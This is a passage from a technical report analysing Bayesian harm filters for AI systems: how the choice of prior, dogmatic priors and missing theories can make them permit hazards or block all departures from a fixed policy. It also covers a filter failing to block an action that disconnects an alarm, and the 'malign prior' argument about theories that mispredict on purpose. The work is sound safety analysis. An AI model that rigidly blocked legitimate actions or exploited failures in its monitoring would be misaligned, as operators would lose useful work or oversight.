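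Language B has a basic word for bursting, so H takes only 13 bits. S now takes 12, because adding words to a vocabulary tends to lengthen the codes for the existing ones. S is 1 bit shorter than H, so it has twice the weight.

Language C comes from routine process control. It has a short expression for "continues as before" and no words for damage, so S takes 8 bits and H takes 20. The 12-bit difference gives S 4,096 times the weight of H.

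The harm probabilities are still 0.001 under S and 0.9 under H, and the harm threshold is still 0.05.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of H | 1/65 | 1/3 | 1/4,097 |
| Posterior average | 0.0148, permit | 0.301, block | 0.0012, permit |
| Maximising rule | 0.9, block | 0.9, block | 0.001, permit |
| α rule, α = 0.05 | 0.001, permit | 0.9, block | 0.001, permit |
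| β rule, β = 0.95 | 0.001, permit | 0.9, block | 0.001, permit |

The pipe and the data are the same in every column. All four rules block the action in language B and permit it in language C. The length of S changes by only 2 bits between A and B, and the length of H by 3, so these two languages are far closer than the invariance theorem requires.

Each rule switches from blocking the action to permitting it at a particular gap. The maximising rule compares 0.9 times the weight of H with 0.001 times the weight of S. These are equal when the odds are 900 to 1 in favour of S, a gap of about 9.8 bits, so the rule blocks the action at a gap of 9 bits and permits it at 10. The posterior average switches at odds of about 17 to 1, or 4.1 bits. The α rule at 0.05 and the β rule at 0.95 switch at 19 to 1, or 4.2 bits. At the stricter settings of 0.01 and 0.99, they switch at 99 to 1, or 6.6 bits.

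The maximising rule blocks the action over the widest range of gaps, and that range widens further when S predicts less harm. If S predicted a harm probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the odds at the switching point would rise to 9,000 to 1, or 13.1 bits, and the rule would block the action in language C as well.

These gaps are tiny compared with those between real programs. If the gap in language A were 2 bits smaller, the three rules that permit the action would block it. An ordinary text file uses 8 bits for each character. Neth's two Python programs differ in length by more than forty characters, or over 300 bits if we count them as plain text. With a gap that large, the longer theory would have no influence under any of the four rules at these settings, however serious the harm it predicted.

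### One hazard or sixteen

A language also determines whether a hazard counts as one theory or many, which can change the verdict, as it did with the four versions of H. Suppose a new version of language B requires each theory to specify the exact opening at which the pipe bursts, out of sixteen positions, rather than just that it bursts beyond the tested range. This takes 4 more bits, so H becomes sixteen variants of 17 bits each. All sixteen positions lie between the tested range and the proposed opening, and every variant still gives the proposed action a harm probability of 0.9.

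The total weight of the hazard is unchanged, because 16 × 2⁻¹⁷ = 2⁻¹³. S still has a posterior of 2/3, and the remaining third is split equally among the 16 variants, so each has 1/48, or about 0.021.

- The posterior average is still 0.301, so it blocks the action.
- The maximising rule compares 0.9 ÷ 48, or about 0.019, with 0.00067 for S. It selects one of the variants and blocks.
- The β rule at 0.95 has to add fourteen variants to S before it reaches the required coverage, and it blocks.
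- The α rule at 0.05 requires the first variant to have 5 per cent of the accumulated total of 33/48, or about 0.034. The variant falls short. For later variants the requirement is higher still, so the plausible set contains only S and the rule permits the action.

A third of the posterior weight predicts a burst, and the α rule ignores all of it.

Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a related requirement for priors, regrouping invariance. A method for choosing priors satisfies it if a group of possibilities gets the same weight whether the method treats the group as a single item or adds up the weights of its members. Equal weighting fails because bursting gets a weight of 1/2 when the list contains only S and H, but 16/17 when it contains S and sixteen variants of H. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the universal simplicity prior approximately satisfies the requirement. In the valve example,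 the total weight on bursting is exactly the same before and after H is divided, but the α rule still reverses its verdict.

Even exact copies of a theory can cause this problem. In the theorem behind the α rule, Bengio and colleagues attach prior weights to the entries on a list, and the same theory may appear under several entries. This could happen in their slot-machine simulation, where two different hidden strings could describe the same rewards. For example, if none of the ten arms had a certain feature, the rewards were the same whether or not the string rewarded that feature.

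Merging copies would not combine the sixteen variants, because they make different predictions for openings between the possible bursting points. A filter could instead merge all theories that predict the same harm for the proposed action, which would restore the full weight of 1/3 in this case. But this would also combine the weights of many far-fetched disaster theories, so the filter might block more harmless actions.

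Dividing a theory also makes the guarantee harder to obtain, because α must be less than δ times the prior of the true entry. With δ at 0.1, α must be below 0.033 if the undivided H is true, but below 0.0021 if one of the sixteen variants is true. Similarly, the β rule requires a β above 0.998 instead of above 0.967, although in this example any one variant in the set is enough to block the action.

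Every extra bit needed to specify the true theory halves the largest α that the theorem allows. A complete account of a chemical plant would need far more than four extra bits. If δ is 0.1, even the α of 10⁻¹⁴ from the travel-adviser test satisfies the condition only if the true theory has a prior above 10⁻¹³. Under a simplicity prior, the theory's description can then be at most roughly 43 bits long, or about five characters of ordinary text.

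## When evidence removes the effect of the language

In the valve example, three description languages produced three different starting ratios between theory S, under which the valve is safe to open, and theory H, under which the pipe bursts. Enough data will remove this difference if the theories predict different observations for the agent, and a short calculation shows how much data it takes. The difference remains for hazards that the agent never tests, so the standard defense of simplicity priors, that the language affects only the starting ratio and enough data will correct it, does not apply to them.

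### The convergence reply

Neth calls this the convergence reply. It relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about two observers who start with different priors and watch the same data. If every event with positive probability for one observer also has positive probability for the other, a condition called absolute continuity, their largest disagreement about any event shrinks to zero as the data accumulate.

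Simplicity priors based on universal machines meet this condition because, by the invariance theorem, changing the machine never reduces a weight to zero. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says that researchers in algorithmic information theory usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every choice.

The agreement holds "almost surely", meaning on all data sequences except a set with probability zero under the observer's own prior. Neth notes that on some sequences two Solomonoff priors never agree. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) proves agreement only for priors that start out sufficiently close. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes, so after any finite number of green emeralds, it gives no reason to expect the next one to be green rather than blue.

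### How fast a handicap shrinks

A formula in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues supplies the missing rate for independent observations. It tracks the logarithm of the true theory's posterior divided by a rival's. Measured in bits, this starts at the difference between their description lengths. Each observation then adds an amount that varies by chance but has a fixed average, the relative entropy:

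relative entropy = sum over possible observations of (true probability) × log₂(true probability ÷ rival's probability)

The relative entropy is zero if the two theories give every observation the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the language makes the true theory's description longer than the rival's, the number of observations needed to draw level is roughly

handicap in bits ÷ relative entropy per observation

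Suppose a seal leaks on 10% of uses, while a rival theory predicts 25%. Each dry use favours the true theory by log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.75), or 0.26 bits, and each leak favours the rival by log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.1), or 1.32 bits. On average, the true theory gains 0.9 × 0.26 − 0.1 × 1.32, or about 0.1 bits per use. If the description language makes the true theory 20 bits longer, it starts at a disadvantage of about a million to one, which about 200 uses make up for. Against a rival that predicts leaks half the time, the average gain is 0.53 bits per use, and about 38 uses are enough.

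These figures are averages. Over 200 uses, chance typically moves the total by about 7 bits in either direction, so the true theory could still be behind. Even once the two theories are equally probable, a cautious α rule with a cut-off of 0.01 keeps the rival in the plausible set until the odds against the rival reach 99 to 1, which takes another 6.6 bits, or about 60 more uses.

A poor choice of language can add only a limited total loss for a system that only predicts. Sterkenburg measures the loss of a prediction as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On every data sequence, the total loss of a weighted mixture exceeds that of any theory in it by at most minus the logarithm of that theory's prior. If the prior is 2⁻²⁰, the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than the theory, however long the sequence. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*,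 gives a similar limit on wrong guesses when a program generates the sequence. Each wrong guess at least halves the probability that the mixture has given to the true sequence, and this probability can't fall below the program's weight. A 20-bit program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, so the mixture can make at most 20 errors.

According to the thesis, changing the machine can introduce a constant large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. An 800-bit interpreter, for example, could permit 800 additional errors. A weather service might tolerate that many over several decades, but a plant could not if each error burst a pipe while its filter was learning.

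### Theories that agree on everything observed

As long as the valve stays inside the tested range, the relative entropy between S and H is zero. The formula then divides by zero, so no number of observations is enough.

This is consistent with the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which concerns the observations that actually arrive. If the filter keeps blocking the wider opening, all observations come from the tested range, and designers who use languages A, B and C agree about those from the first day. They still disagree about what would happen if the valve opened further. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the same limit for the theoretical agent AIXI, which learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

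In an intermediate case, S and H might make different predictions only on days when a pump fails, which affects one opening in 10,000. If each of those days yields 0.1 bits of evidence, the average is 0.00001 bits per opening, and a 20-bit handicap lasts for about two million openings. Evidence would eventually remove the effect of the language, but probably not within the life of the pipe.

### Approximations that need not agree

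Even if every hazard showed up in the data, the convergence reply would still apply only to exact Solomonoff priors, whereas real systems have to use computable approximations. Neth argues that this undermines the reply.

His argument starts from a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable prior over sequences of 0s and 1s, the construction builds a sequence by choosing, at each step, the digit to which the prior gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because the prior is. Each digit had a probability of at most one half when it was chosen, so every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

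Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and then they are not absolutely continuous with respect to each other and need not converge. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of the two priors then gives a positive probability to polarisation, in which shared data drive the two towards maximal disagreement. Agreement can fail, for example, when one prior treats every digit as a fair coin toss and the other is certain of endless zeros. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, and the second gives it 1.

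So the defender has to choose between an exact prior that nobody can compute and an approximation without guaranteed convergence. Sterkenburg also points out that someone has to decide when to stop refining the approximation and make a prediction. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is no longer universal.

Neth considers the objection that the agent's real prior is still the exact one, and the approximation is only a tool for estimating it. He doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it can't compute. Designers could also require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. That would restore convergence, but it would add an assumption about the world that Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid.

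This extra assumption restricts a cautious filter little, because a filter with a finite list of theories already makes it. If two priors give every theory on the same list a weight above zero, their predictions converge. The dilemma matters more when two teams use different search procedures, because a theory that one team never finds has a weight of zero in that team's filter.

### An agent that never leaves its policy

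If the data can't weaken a theory about an untested action, a prior can use such a theory to control what the agent does. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI with what they call the dogmatic prior. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a policy, which is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history. Any computable policy will do, including "do nothing".
2. Take an ordinary universal prior over environments, with rewards between 0 and 1.
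3. Define a "hell" environment. While the agent follows the policy, it produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the ordinary prior. After the first departure, every reward is zero forever.
4. Mix the two, giving hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. After rescaling, their shares are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

The mixture still gives every environment on the original list a weight above zero, so it is a universal prior. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so their shares never change. An agent that departs from the policy earns nothing in hell and at most 1 elsewhere, so the expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Leike and Hutter prove that the agent therefore follows the policy as long as the policy's expected value under the ordinary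 prior is above ε.

If ε is 0.01, hell has 99 per cent of the weight and the agent values any departure from its policy at less than 0.01, so it will stick to almost any policy. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and its policy gets only every third digit right. The agent never tries random guessing, which would do better.

This prior does not require a very different language. Leike and Hutter calculate the length of the prefix that lets each machine run the other's programs. Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for an ε of 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary one takes enough bits to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, plus a constant. For a simple policy like "do nothing", that description can be short.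 Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic machine unnatural, but they report that Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to define natural machines failed.

There are exceptions. The threat of endless punishment doesn't deter an agent that values only its next reward. A sufficiently far-sighted agent also learns to act optimally if it can get from any state to any other in every environment on its list, because it can then undo every mistake. Leike's thesis, however, extends the theorem to lists that don't contain the mixture itself, by giving each environment its own copy with hell attached.

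### The same prior in a cautious filter

Leike and Hutter's theorem is about an agent that maximises reward. The extension to filters below is original to this report.

Let D be a theory whose predictions equal the posterior-weighted average of all the other theories' predictions for as long as the agent follows a given policy. If the agent departs from the policy, D predicts harm with probability 1. Give D a prior of α, the cut-off in the α rule, and multiply every other theory's prior by 1 − α.

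While the agent follows the policy, D and the rest of the mixture assign the same probability to the data, so the posterior of D stays at exactly its prior weight, α. That weight is always enough to put D in the plausible set. The filter therefore blocks every departure from the policy, and only a departure could produce evidence against D.

The change to the rest of the prior is tiny. With α at 0.001, every other theory loses a thousandth of its weight, which is equivalent to making its description 0.0014 bits longer. The other rules are open to the same construction if D has slightly more than the weight shown here:

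| Rule | Weight of D | Cost to every other theory |
|---|---|---|
| α rule, α = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0014 bits |
| α rule, α = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.074 bits |
| β rule, β = 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0014 bits |
| Posterior average, C = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.074 bits |
| Maximising rule, C = 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.070 bits |

A filter is easier to lock into a policy than AIXI is, and harder to get out of it. AIXI abandons the policy once it expects almost no reward from it. A filter doesn't consider rewards, so it would enforce the policy even if the plant were going bankrupt. The α rule's safety guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out underestimates of harm, and its condition hardly changes when the true theory's prior falls by a thousandth.

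A simplicity prior can include something similar to D by accident, though nobody would add D on purpose. Suppose each theory has a twin that makes the same predictions and adds that any departure from the operating manual ends in disaster. The length of the added clause determines the ratio of the theory's weight to its twin's. Once one theory holds nearly all the weight, its twin enters the plausible set at α = 0.001 if the clause is at most 9 bits long. At the α of 10⁻¹⁴ from the travel-adviser test, the clause can be 46 bits long, or just under six characters of text. A smaller α makes the condition of the safety theorem easier to meet but also admits more of these twins.

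More evidence about other matters can make this worse. While the weight is spread over many theories, each twin may be too light to pass the cut-off. When the data concentrate the weight on one theory, its twin gains weight too. With a 9-bit clause and α at 0.001, the twin is certain to be in the set once the original theory holds a little over half the weight.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

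Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the two theories differ on what counts as harm. A filter learns about harm from records, such as alarm logs or accident reports. Under one theory, the harm label means that harm has occurred, while under the other it means that someone or something has recorded harm. The theories otherwise make the same predictions.

While the recording works, the "occurred" and "recorded" theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If the recording fails, the faulty record becomes part of the data. The "recorded" theory predicted that record better, so the "occurred" theory loses weight, perhaps dramatically, even though it describes what the designers care about.

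How serious this is depends on the description language. A log entry is easier to define than harm, so suppose the "recorded" theory is 12 bits shorter. The "occurred" theory then has a posterior of 1/4,097, which is too low for the plausible set when α is 0.001. Only the "recorded" theory remains, so the filter does not block an action that disconnects the alarm.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a small α as the remedy. As α approaches zero, so does the probability that either theory leaves the plausible set before the first recording failure. If the "occurred" theory treats tampering with the records as harm, the filter can then block the first attempt. In the example, an α of 0.0001 would be low enough. But it would also add dogmatic theories to the plausible set, because it would admit twins with clauses of up to 13 bits.

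### Demonstrations and safe tests

A mentor's demonstrations can stop D from influencing a filter. A mentor who departs from the manual without causing a disaster refutes D immediately, because D assigned that outcome zero probability.

Some dogmatic theories are consistent with every possible demonstration. One of them predicts that every action the mentor has never taken ends in disaster. If that theory starts with enough weight, the filter only ever permits what the mentor has already done. Such a filter may still be useful. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent designed by Vanessa Kosoy that takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor do so. It performs well when there are finitely many states and the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. In a more complicated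 world, the exact same situation may never come up twice, so this rule might never let the agent act.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. Asking the mentor to approve the agent's proposals is therefore riskier than letting the mentor choose what to do.

A safe test is better when one exists. Suppose H also implies that the pipe is already under strain, so a gauge reads high on 25% of openings inside the tested range, compared with 10% under S. The relative entropy is then about 0.13 bits per reading if H is true and 0.10 if S is true. With α at 0.05, the filter switches between its two verdicts when S is 4.2 bits ahead of H.

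- If H is true, language B blocks the action from the start. On average, language A switches to blocking after 13 readings and language C after 58.
- If S is true, languages A and C permit the action from the start, and language B follows after about 31 readings.

After about sixty readings, the rule would on average reach the right verdict in all three languages, although a careful engineer would collect several times as many to allow for bad luck. The convergence reply works here as its defenders intend, because H now makes a prediction about the tested range. A version of H in which the pipe bursts without earlier strain fits the gauge readings as well as S does, so its weight relative to S still depends on the language.

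### The danger of exploring

An agent could also overcome its prior by trying untested actions itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration to remedy dogmatic priors, for example through Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent draws one theory at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that theory were true, and then draws again. It will eventually draw a theory under which the untested action is excellent, and will then try the action. Leike proves in his thesis that the expected value of this behaviour approaches the best achievable from the agent's current position, whatever the universal prior. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, explores whenever it expects to learn enough, and it has a similar guarantee.

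Cohen and colleagues show that such guarantees can be dangerous for the agent. Suppose an agent's performance is certain to approach the optimum in every computable environment, and the true environment offers no way to secure near-maximal rewards forever. Then, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

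The proof resembles the dogmatic prior, but with reward in place of punishment. For anything the agent has stopped trying, there is a computable environment that matches the true one so far and would give maximal rewards forever if the agent tried it once more. An agent with this guarantee can't ignore that environment, so it has to keep trying everything. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He sensibly never tested it, so he never settled the question.

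Even without a dogmatic prior, a Bayesian agent may stop exploring for good reasons. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while a risky one gives nothing before some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming. Trying the risky action at the start is worthwhile. But if it fails at step 100, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103, and further attempts are no longer worth the lost reward. The agent then never finds out whether the risky action would eventually give the higher reward, which still has a probability of 1/103.

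Exploration is much less dangerous if the agent can undo its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues list several ways to keep mistakes mostly reversible, such as exploring in a simulator or taking only actions that probably allow a return to the current state. For the valve, an engineer might suggest opening it slightly further each time.

However, a series of steps can carry a large total risk even when the risk of each step is small. In the version of language B with sixteen possible bursting points, S has a posterior of 2/3 and each variant of H has 1/48. If the agent moves the valve through the sixteen positions one at a time, the posterior average of harm rises from about 0.02 for the first step to about 0.03 for the last. The filter permits every step because each is below the threshold of 0.05. But the sixteen variants have a combined posterior of 1/3, so the chance that the pipe bursts at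 some point is about 33 per cent. The maximising rule would block the first step, because the variant that predicts a burst there has the largest product of posterior and harm.

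## Theories the language cannot express

In the examples so far, the theory that was right about the pipe always had some weight, and the question was whether it had enough. It may instead have a prior of zero, because the description language cannot express it or because the program that searches for theories never finds it.

Designers can cope with a small prior by lowering α or collecting more evidence. If the prior is zero, α would have to be negative to satisfy the safety theorem's condition, and no amount of evidence helps.

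### Is the guarantee circular?

An unsigned draft from 2026, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that realizability, the requirement that the true theory have a prior above zero, makes the guarantee circular. The forum LessWrong rejected the draft automatically under its rule against text written with language models, but the argument deserves an answer whoever or whatever wrote it. It has three premises:

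1. If the true theory is missing from the list, the theorem guarantees nothing, not even approximately.
2. To rule this out, someone must verify that the list contains a theory that models the world correctly in every detail relevant to harm.
3. For a system with open-ended uses, this amounts to verifying that its model of the world is adequate, which is the problem that the guarantee was supposed to solve.

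A guarantee can still hold when the true theory is missing from the list. The proof also works with a stand-in that never predicts less harm than the true theory and whose likelihood is always at least 1/k of the true theory's, although Bengio and colleagues do not discuss this extension. By Ville's inequality, the stand-in's posterior stays above δ times its prior divided by k, with probability at least 1 − δ. With a prior of 0.01, a δ of 0.1 and a k of 8, the guarantee holds for any α below 0.000125.

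The stand-in's total loss relative to the truth must therefore stay within a fixed limit, here 3 bits, however many observations are made. Even a small loss per observation eventually exceeds that limit if it continues at a steady rate. A theory that puts a leak rate at 10% when it is really 12% loses 0.003 bits per use on average, which adds up to 3 bits after about 1,000 uses.

Being able to check the list also doesn't mean being able to check the whole model of the world, because people can know that a list contains the right answer without knowing which answer is right. Someone who has forgotten the combination to a four-digit lock still knows that it is one of 10,000. In the slot-machine simulation, the researchers knew that the hidden string was one of 1,024, but the filter still had to learn which one.

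Open-ended domains have no such obvious list. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond with a very broad language, in which theories are causal models written in natural language, mathematics or code of any length. They argue that this language can express every known scientific model, citing the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The argument isn't circular, because it uses no knowledge of pipes or any other hazard, but it does assume that some program reproduces the world's true probabilities exactly.

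With a broad language, the difficulty is choosing α. The designers need a lower limit on the true theory's prior, so they have to judge how long that theory's description might be. That judgment requires some of the knowledge the draft says they lack. The objection is wrong about circularity but right that nobody can currently check the condition for a system with open-ended uses.

The 2026 paper also argues that the exact posterior is safe to use behind the filter if it meets a condition called guardrail adequacy, which requires the risk of harm calculated from the posterior to stay below a limit. A posterior that leaves out a hazard can still meet this condition.

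### The closest theory

Bayes' rule divides all the weight among the theories on the list even if every one of them is wrong. As independent observations accumulate, the weight concentrates on the theories with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, credits Berk with the early results and extends them to observations that depend on earlier ones.

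In Shalizi's example, a source produces 0s and 1s, and the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Each theory on the list uses only a fixed number of past digits. If those digits are all 1s, they don't show whether the number of 1s in the current block is odd or even so far. The more digits a theory uses, the closer it comes to the truth, but none matches it. Shalizi proves convergence under conditions that involve both the prior and the source of the data, but he could not find conditions on the prior alone that guarantee it.

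The closest theory in this sense is the best predictor of the data, but it is not necessarily good at anything else. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) calls a task "associated" if the closest theory is also the best available theory for that task. In ordinary linear regression, one such task is predicting with a small squared error. Estimating the harm of an untested action is generally not an associated task.

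The example of the pipe gauge shows how large the error can be. The gauge reads high on 10% of openings if S is true and on 25% if H is true. Suppose that both theories are wrong because the outside of the pipe has corroded. Corrosion hardly affects the gauge, which reads high on 12% of openings, but a wider opening would burst the pipe with a probability of 0.9. The description language has no terms for corrosion, and in its theories pipes burst only from strain, which shows on the gauge.

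The relative entropy from the truth is 0.003 bits per reading for S and 0.076 for H, so S gains about 0.073 bits on H with each reading. In language B, the α rule at 0.05 correctly blocks the wider opening at first, but switches to permitting it after about 45 readings on average. The maximising rule makes the same switch after about 120.

Further readings only strengthen the mistake. S is off by two percentage points about the gauge, an error an engineer would need roughly 2,000 readings to notice, but it is off by a factor of 900 about the burst.

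### A list of all computable theories

One remedy is to put every computable theory on the list, as Solomonoff's prior does. The corrosion theory then has a positive prior in any universal language. But if corrosion has to be defined in elementary terms, the theory might take 200 bits, and an α small enough to include it would also include a vast number of far-fetched disaster theories.

This remedy makes the choice of description language matter again, because the language determines whether corrosion takes 200 bits or 20 to describe. A real program can search only part of the list, so corrosion may still get a prior of zero.

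### None of the above

Designers could instead keep a short list of hypotheses and reserve some probability for "none of the above", called a catch-all hypothesis. *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces a discussion of this idea between the statisticians Barnard, Bartlett and Lindley. Lindley was willing to add a new hypothesis whenever somebody thought of one. Bartlett objected that its prior would then be zero one day and non-zero the next. Lindley answered that he could reserve probability ε for other hypotheses from the start. Barnard replied that all the other probabilities would then depend on ε, which "may be anything up to 1", and that the choice of letter had an emotional significance (ε usually denotes a small number).

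A cautious filter needs both a weight and a harm probability for the reserve. Suppose the reserve has a posterior of 0.06 and a single listed theory has the remaining 0.94. That theory gives the proposed action a harm probability of 0.001, and the harm threshold is 0.05.

| Harm probability of the reserve | Posterior average | α rule, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002, permit | 0.02, permit |
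| 0.5 | 0.031, permit | 0.5, block |
| 1 | 0.061, block | 1, block |

If this harm probability is the same for every action, the reserve either has no effect on what the α rule blocks or makes it block everything. The designers could set it low for familiar actions and high for unfamiliar ones, but they would first have to judge which actions resemble each other. Opening the valve slightly further than before might seem familiar to one engineer and not to another.

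The reserve also needs a likelihood, or Bayes' rule cannot update its weight. If that likelihood treats each gauge reading as a fair coin toss, the reserve loses about 0.47 bits per reading to S, and after 20 readings its weight relative to S has fallen by a factor of more than 600. The reserve shrinks toward zero because S predicts the gauge well, even though the missing corrosion theory would predict it slightly better. If the reserve's prediction is instead set to the average prediction of the listed theories, its weight never changes from the value the designers chose.

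Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, describe the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When somebody proposes a new theory, the method splits the catch-all into that theory and a new catch-all. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that this procedure loses the usual guarantee of converging on the truth, because people could endlessly propose false theories, each tailored to the data so far.

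The paper restores a version of the guarantee by limiting the priors of new theories and giving each one the same likelihood on past observations that the agent had assigned. A corrosion theory would therefore start with only its share of the reserve, even if it explained years of odd readings.

Past surprises might help set the size of the reserve. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models an agent with beliefs about whether the next object it samples will be of a new kind. But the frequency of surprises does not show how harmful the next one will be.

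### Adding a concept later

Suppose an inspector tells the designers about corrosion, and they add it to the language. They now have to divide the weight again. In 2013 the economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this, called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If S had twice the weight of H before, it still has twice the weight afterwards. The rule does not determine how much weight corrosion should get.

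The old ratios should sometimes change too. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they may be planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. "They are warm friends" becomes more likely relative to "they are having an affair". Similarly, engineers who learn about corrosion may realise that it weakens metal under strain, which would make H more likely relative to S.

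A defender of reverse Bayesianism could split the change into two steps, first expanding awareness with the ratios fixed and then learning in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a more general two-step rule, which reduces to reverse Bayesianism when the learning step changes nothing. Steele and Stefánsson reject this defence against their examples because the second step would be odd, spontaneous learning without new evidence.

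Reverse Bayesianism also depends on the language, because Steele and Stefánsson's version preserves only the probability ratios between "basic" propositions. Suppose S has 99 per cent of the weight and H has 1 per cent. If "holds" and "bursts" are the basic propositions, bursting must keep a total of 1 per cent and corrosion can only take a share of that, so the α rule at 0.05 still permits the action. If S and H are basic, the engineers may give corrosion 10 per cent and shrink the other two in proportion, and the rule blocks the action. Steele and Stefánsson accept this dependence because they think basic propositions reflect what a person is aware of, but a filter's designers have to choose its basic propositions.

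The rule also does little to restrict decisions. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, prove that in Karni and Vierø's model, learning of new consequences can reverse preferences between available actions in any way.

In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) built an agent that adds new concepts as it learns. In their motivating example, a barley farmer who has never heard of fungus loses much of a harvest to it, and a neighbour explains the cause and recommends fungicide. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the agent learned to act optimally even when it started unaware of crucial factors.

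This success depended on an expert who knew the entire problem and always gave sincere, relevant advice. The agent also preferred the simplest model that fitted the evidence and the smallest change to its existing model, and both preferences act as a prior. A filter would need the expert's advice before the first pipe burst, but the farmer got it only afterward.

### Learning more slowly

A filter could also give the data less influence. In a tempered posterior, each theory's weight is proportional to

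prior × likelihood^η

where η, the learning rate, is usually between 0 and 1. At 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at 0 the prior never changes.

Grünwald and van Ommen show why this can help. In one experiment, they fitted curves to 100 points, about half of them scattered around a flat line and the rest exactly on it. Their models wrongly assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The flat line was among the candidates and had a substantial prior, but standard Bayesian updating favoured needlessly complicated curves that predicted badly. So the posterior may not settle on the closest theory. A learning rate of about 0.4 largely solved the problem.

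The best learning rate η depends on the unknown truth. Choosing η by Bayesian methods failed because they tended to select a value close to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tests how well theories drawn at random from each tempered posterior predict each next observation, and picks the η with the smallest total loss. It chooses a low η only if the ordinary posterior remains spread over theories that make different predictions.

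With the corroded pipe, the posterior soon concentrates on S, so SafeBayes would probably lower η little, if at all. Even if the designers set η to 0.1, S would still gain on H, and the α rule in language B would permit the action after about 450 readings instead of 45. Tempering also makes the original prior's influence last longer. The 20-bit handicap that took about 200 uses of the seal to overcome would take about 2,000.

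### Partial theories

Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest, as an open problem, looking for safety bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before they make a dangerous decision. Such bounds might not require a positive prior on a single model that is right about everything.

A partial theory of the pipe might be that salt air corrodes the metal and that a corroded pipe bursts if the valve opens past the mark. This theory leaves out the pumps and the gauge, so it assigns no probability to most of the data, and Bayes' rule cannot give it a posterior until someone fills the gaps. If the designers fill them with the average prediction of the other theories, the corrosion theory keeps its prior weight until an observation bears on it directly. The same is true of the theory about the whistling operator, which is at least as short.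 The designers would have to decide in advance how much weight each theory deserves.

In LawZero's 2026 design, the Explainer already works with such fragments, proposing small sets of statements that may be relevant to a question. The predictor estimates how probable the statements are, and the system can average its answers over several sets. If the Explainer never proposes a statement about corrosion when the question is about the valve, this averaging cannot reveal the hazard. The range of statements the trained Explainer tends to propose therefore acts as another prior.

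## Do simplicity priors favour theories that mispredict on purpose?

The twins in the dogmatic example needed an added clause, and so a longer description, to make their false predictions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that some programs may make a false prediction without such a clause, because they simulate worlds whose intelligent inhabitants decide when to make it. If such programs are short enough, a simplicity prior over all programs is "malign", meaning that it gives much of its weight to theories that predict correctly until an error would benefit those inhabitants.

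### The argument

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, works through Christiano's argument in detail. It has six premises:

1. A simplicity prior counts the length of a program, not its running time. A program that simulates an entire universe can be short if the universe has simple laws and a simple starting state.
2. Some of these universes produce intelligent beings. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Xu guesses that the rule, a suitable starting pattern and an instruction for reading one cell as output take about 16 bytes together, within a plausible range of 10 to 1,000.
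3. Some of the beings discover that a short program describes their world. They realise that their behaviour affects the predictions of anyone who uses a simplicity prior, and they want to exploit this.
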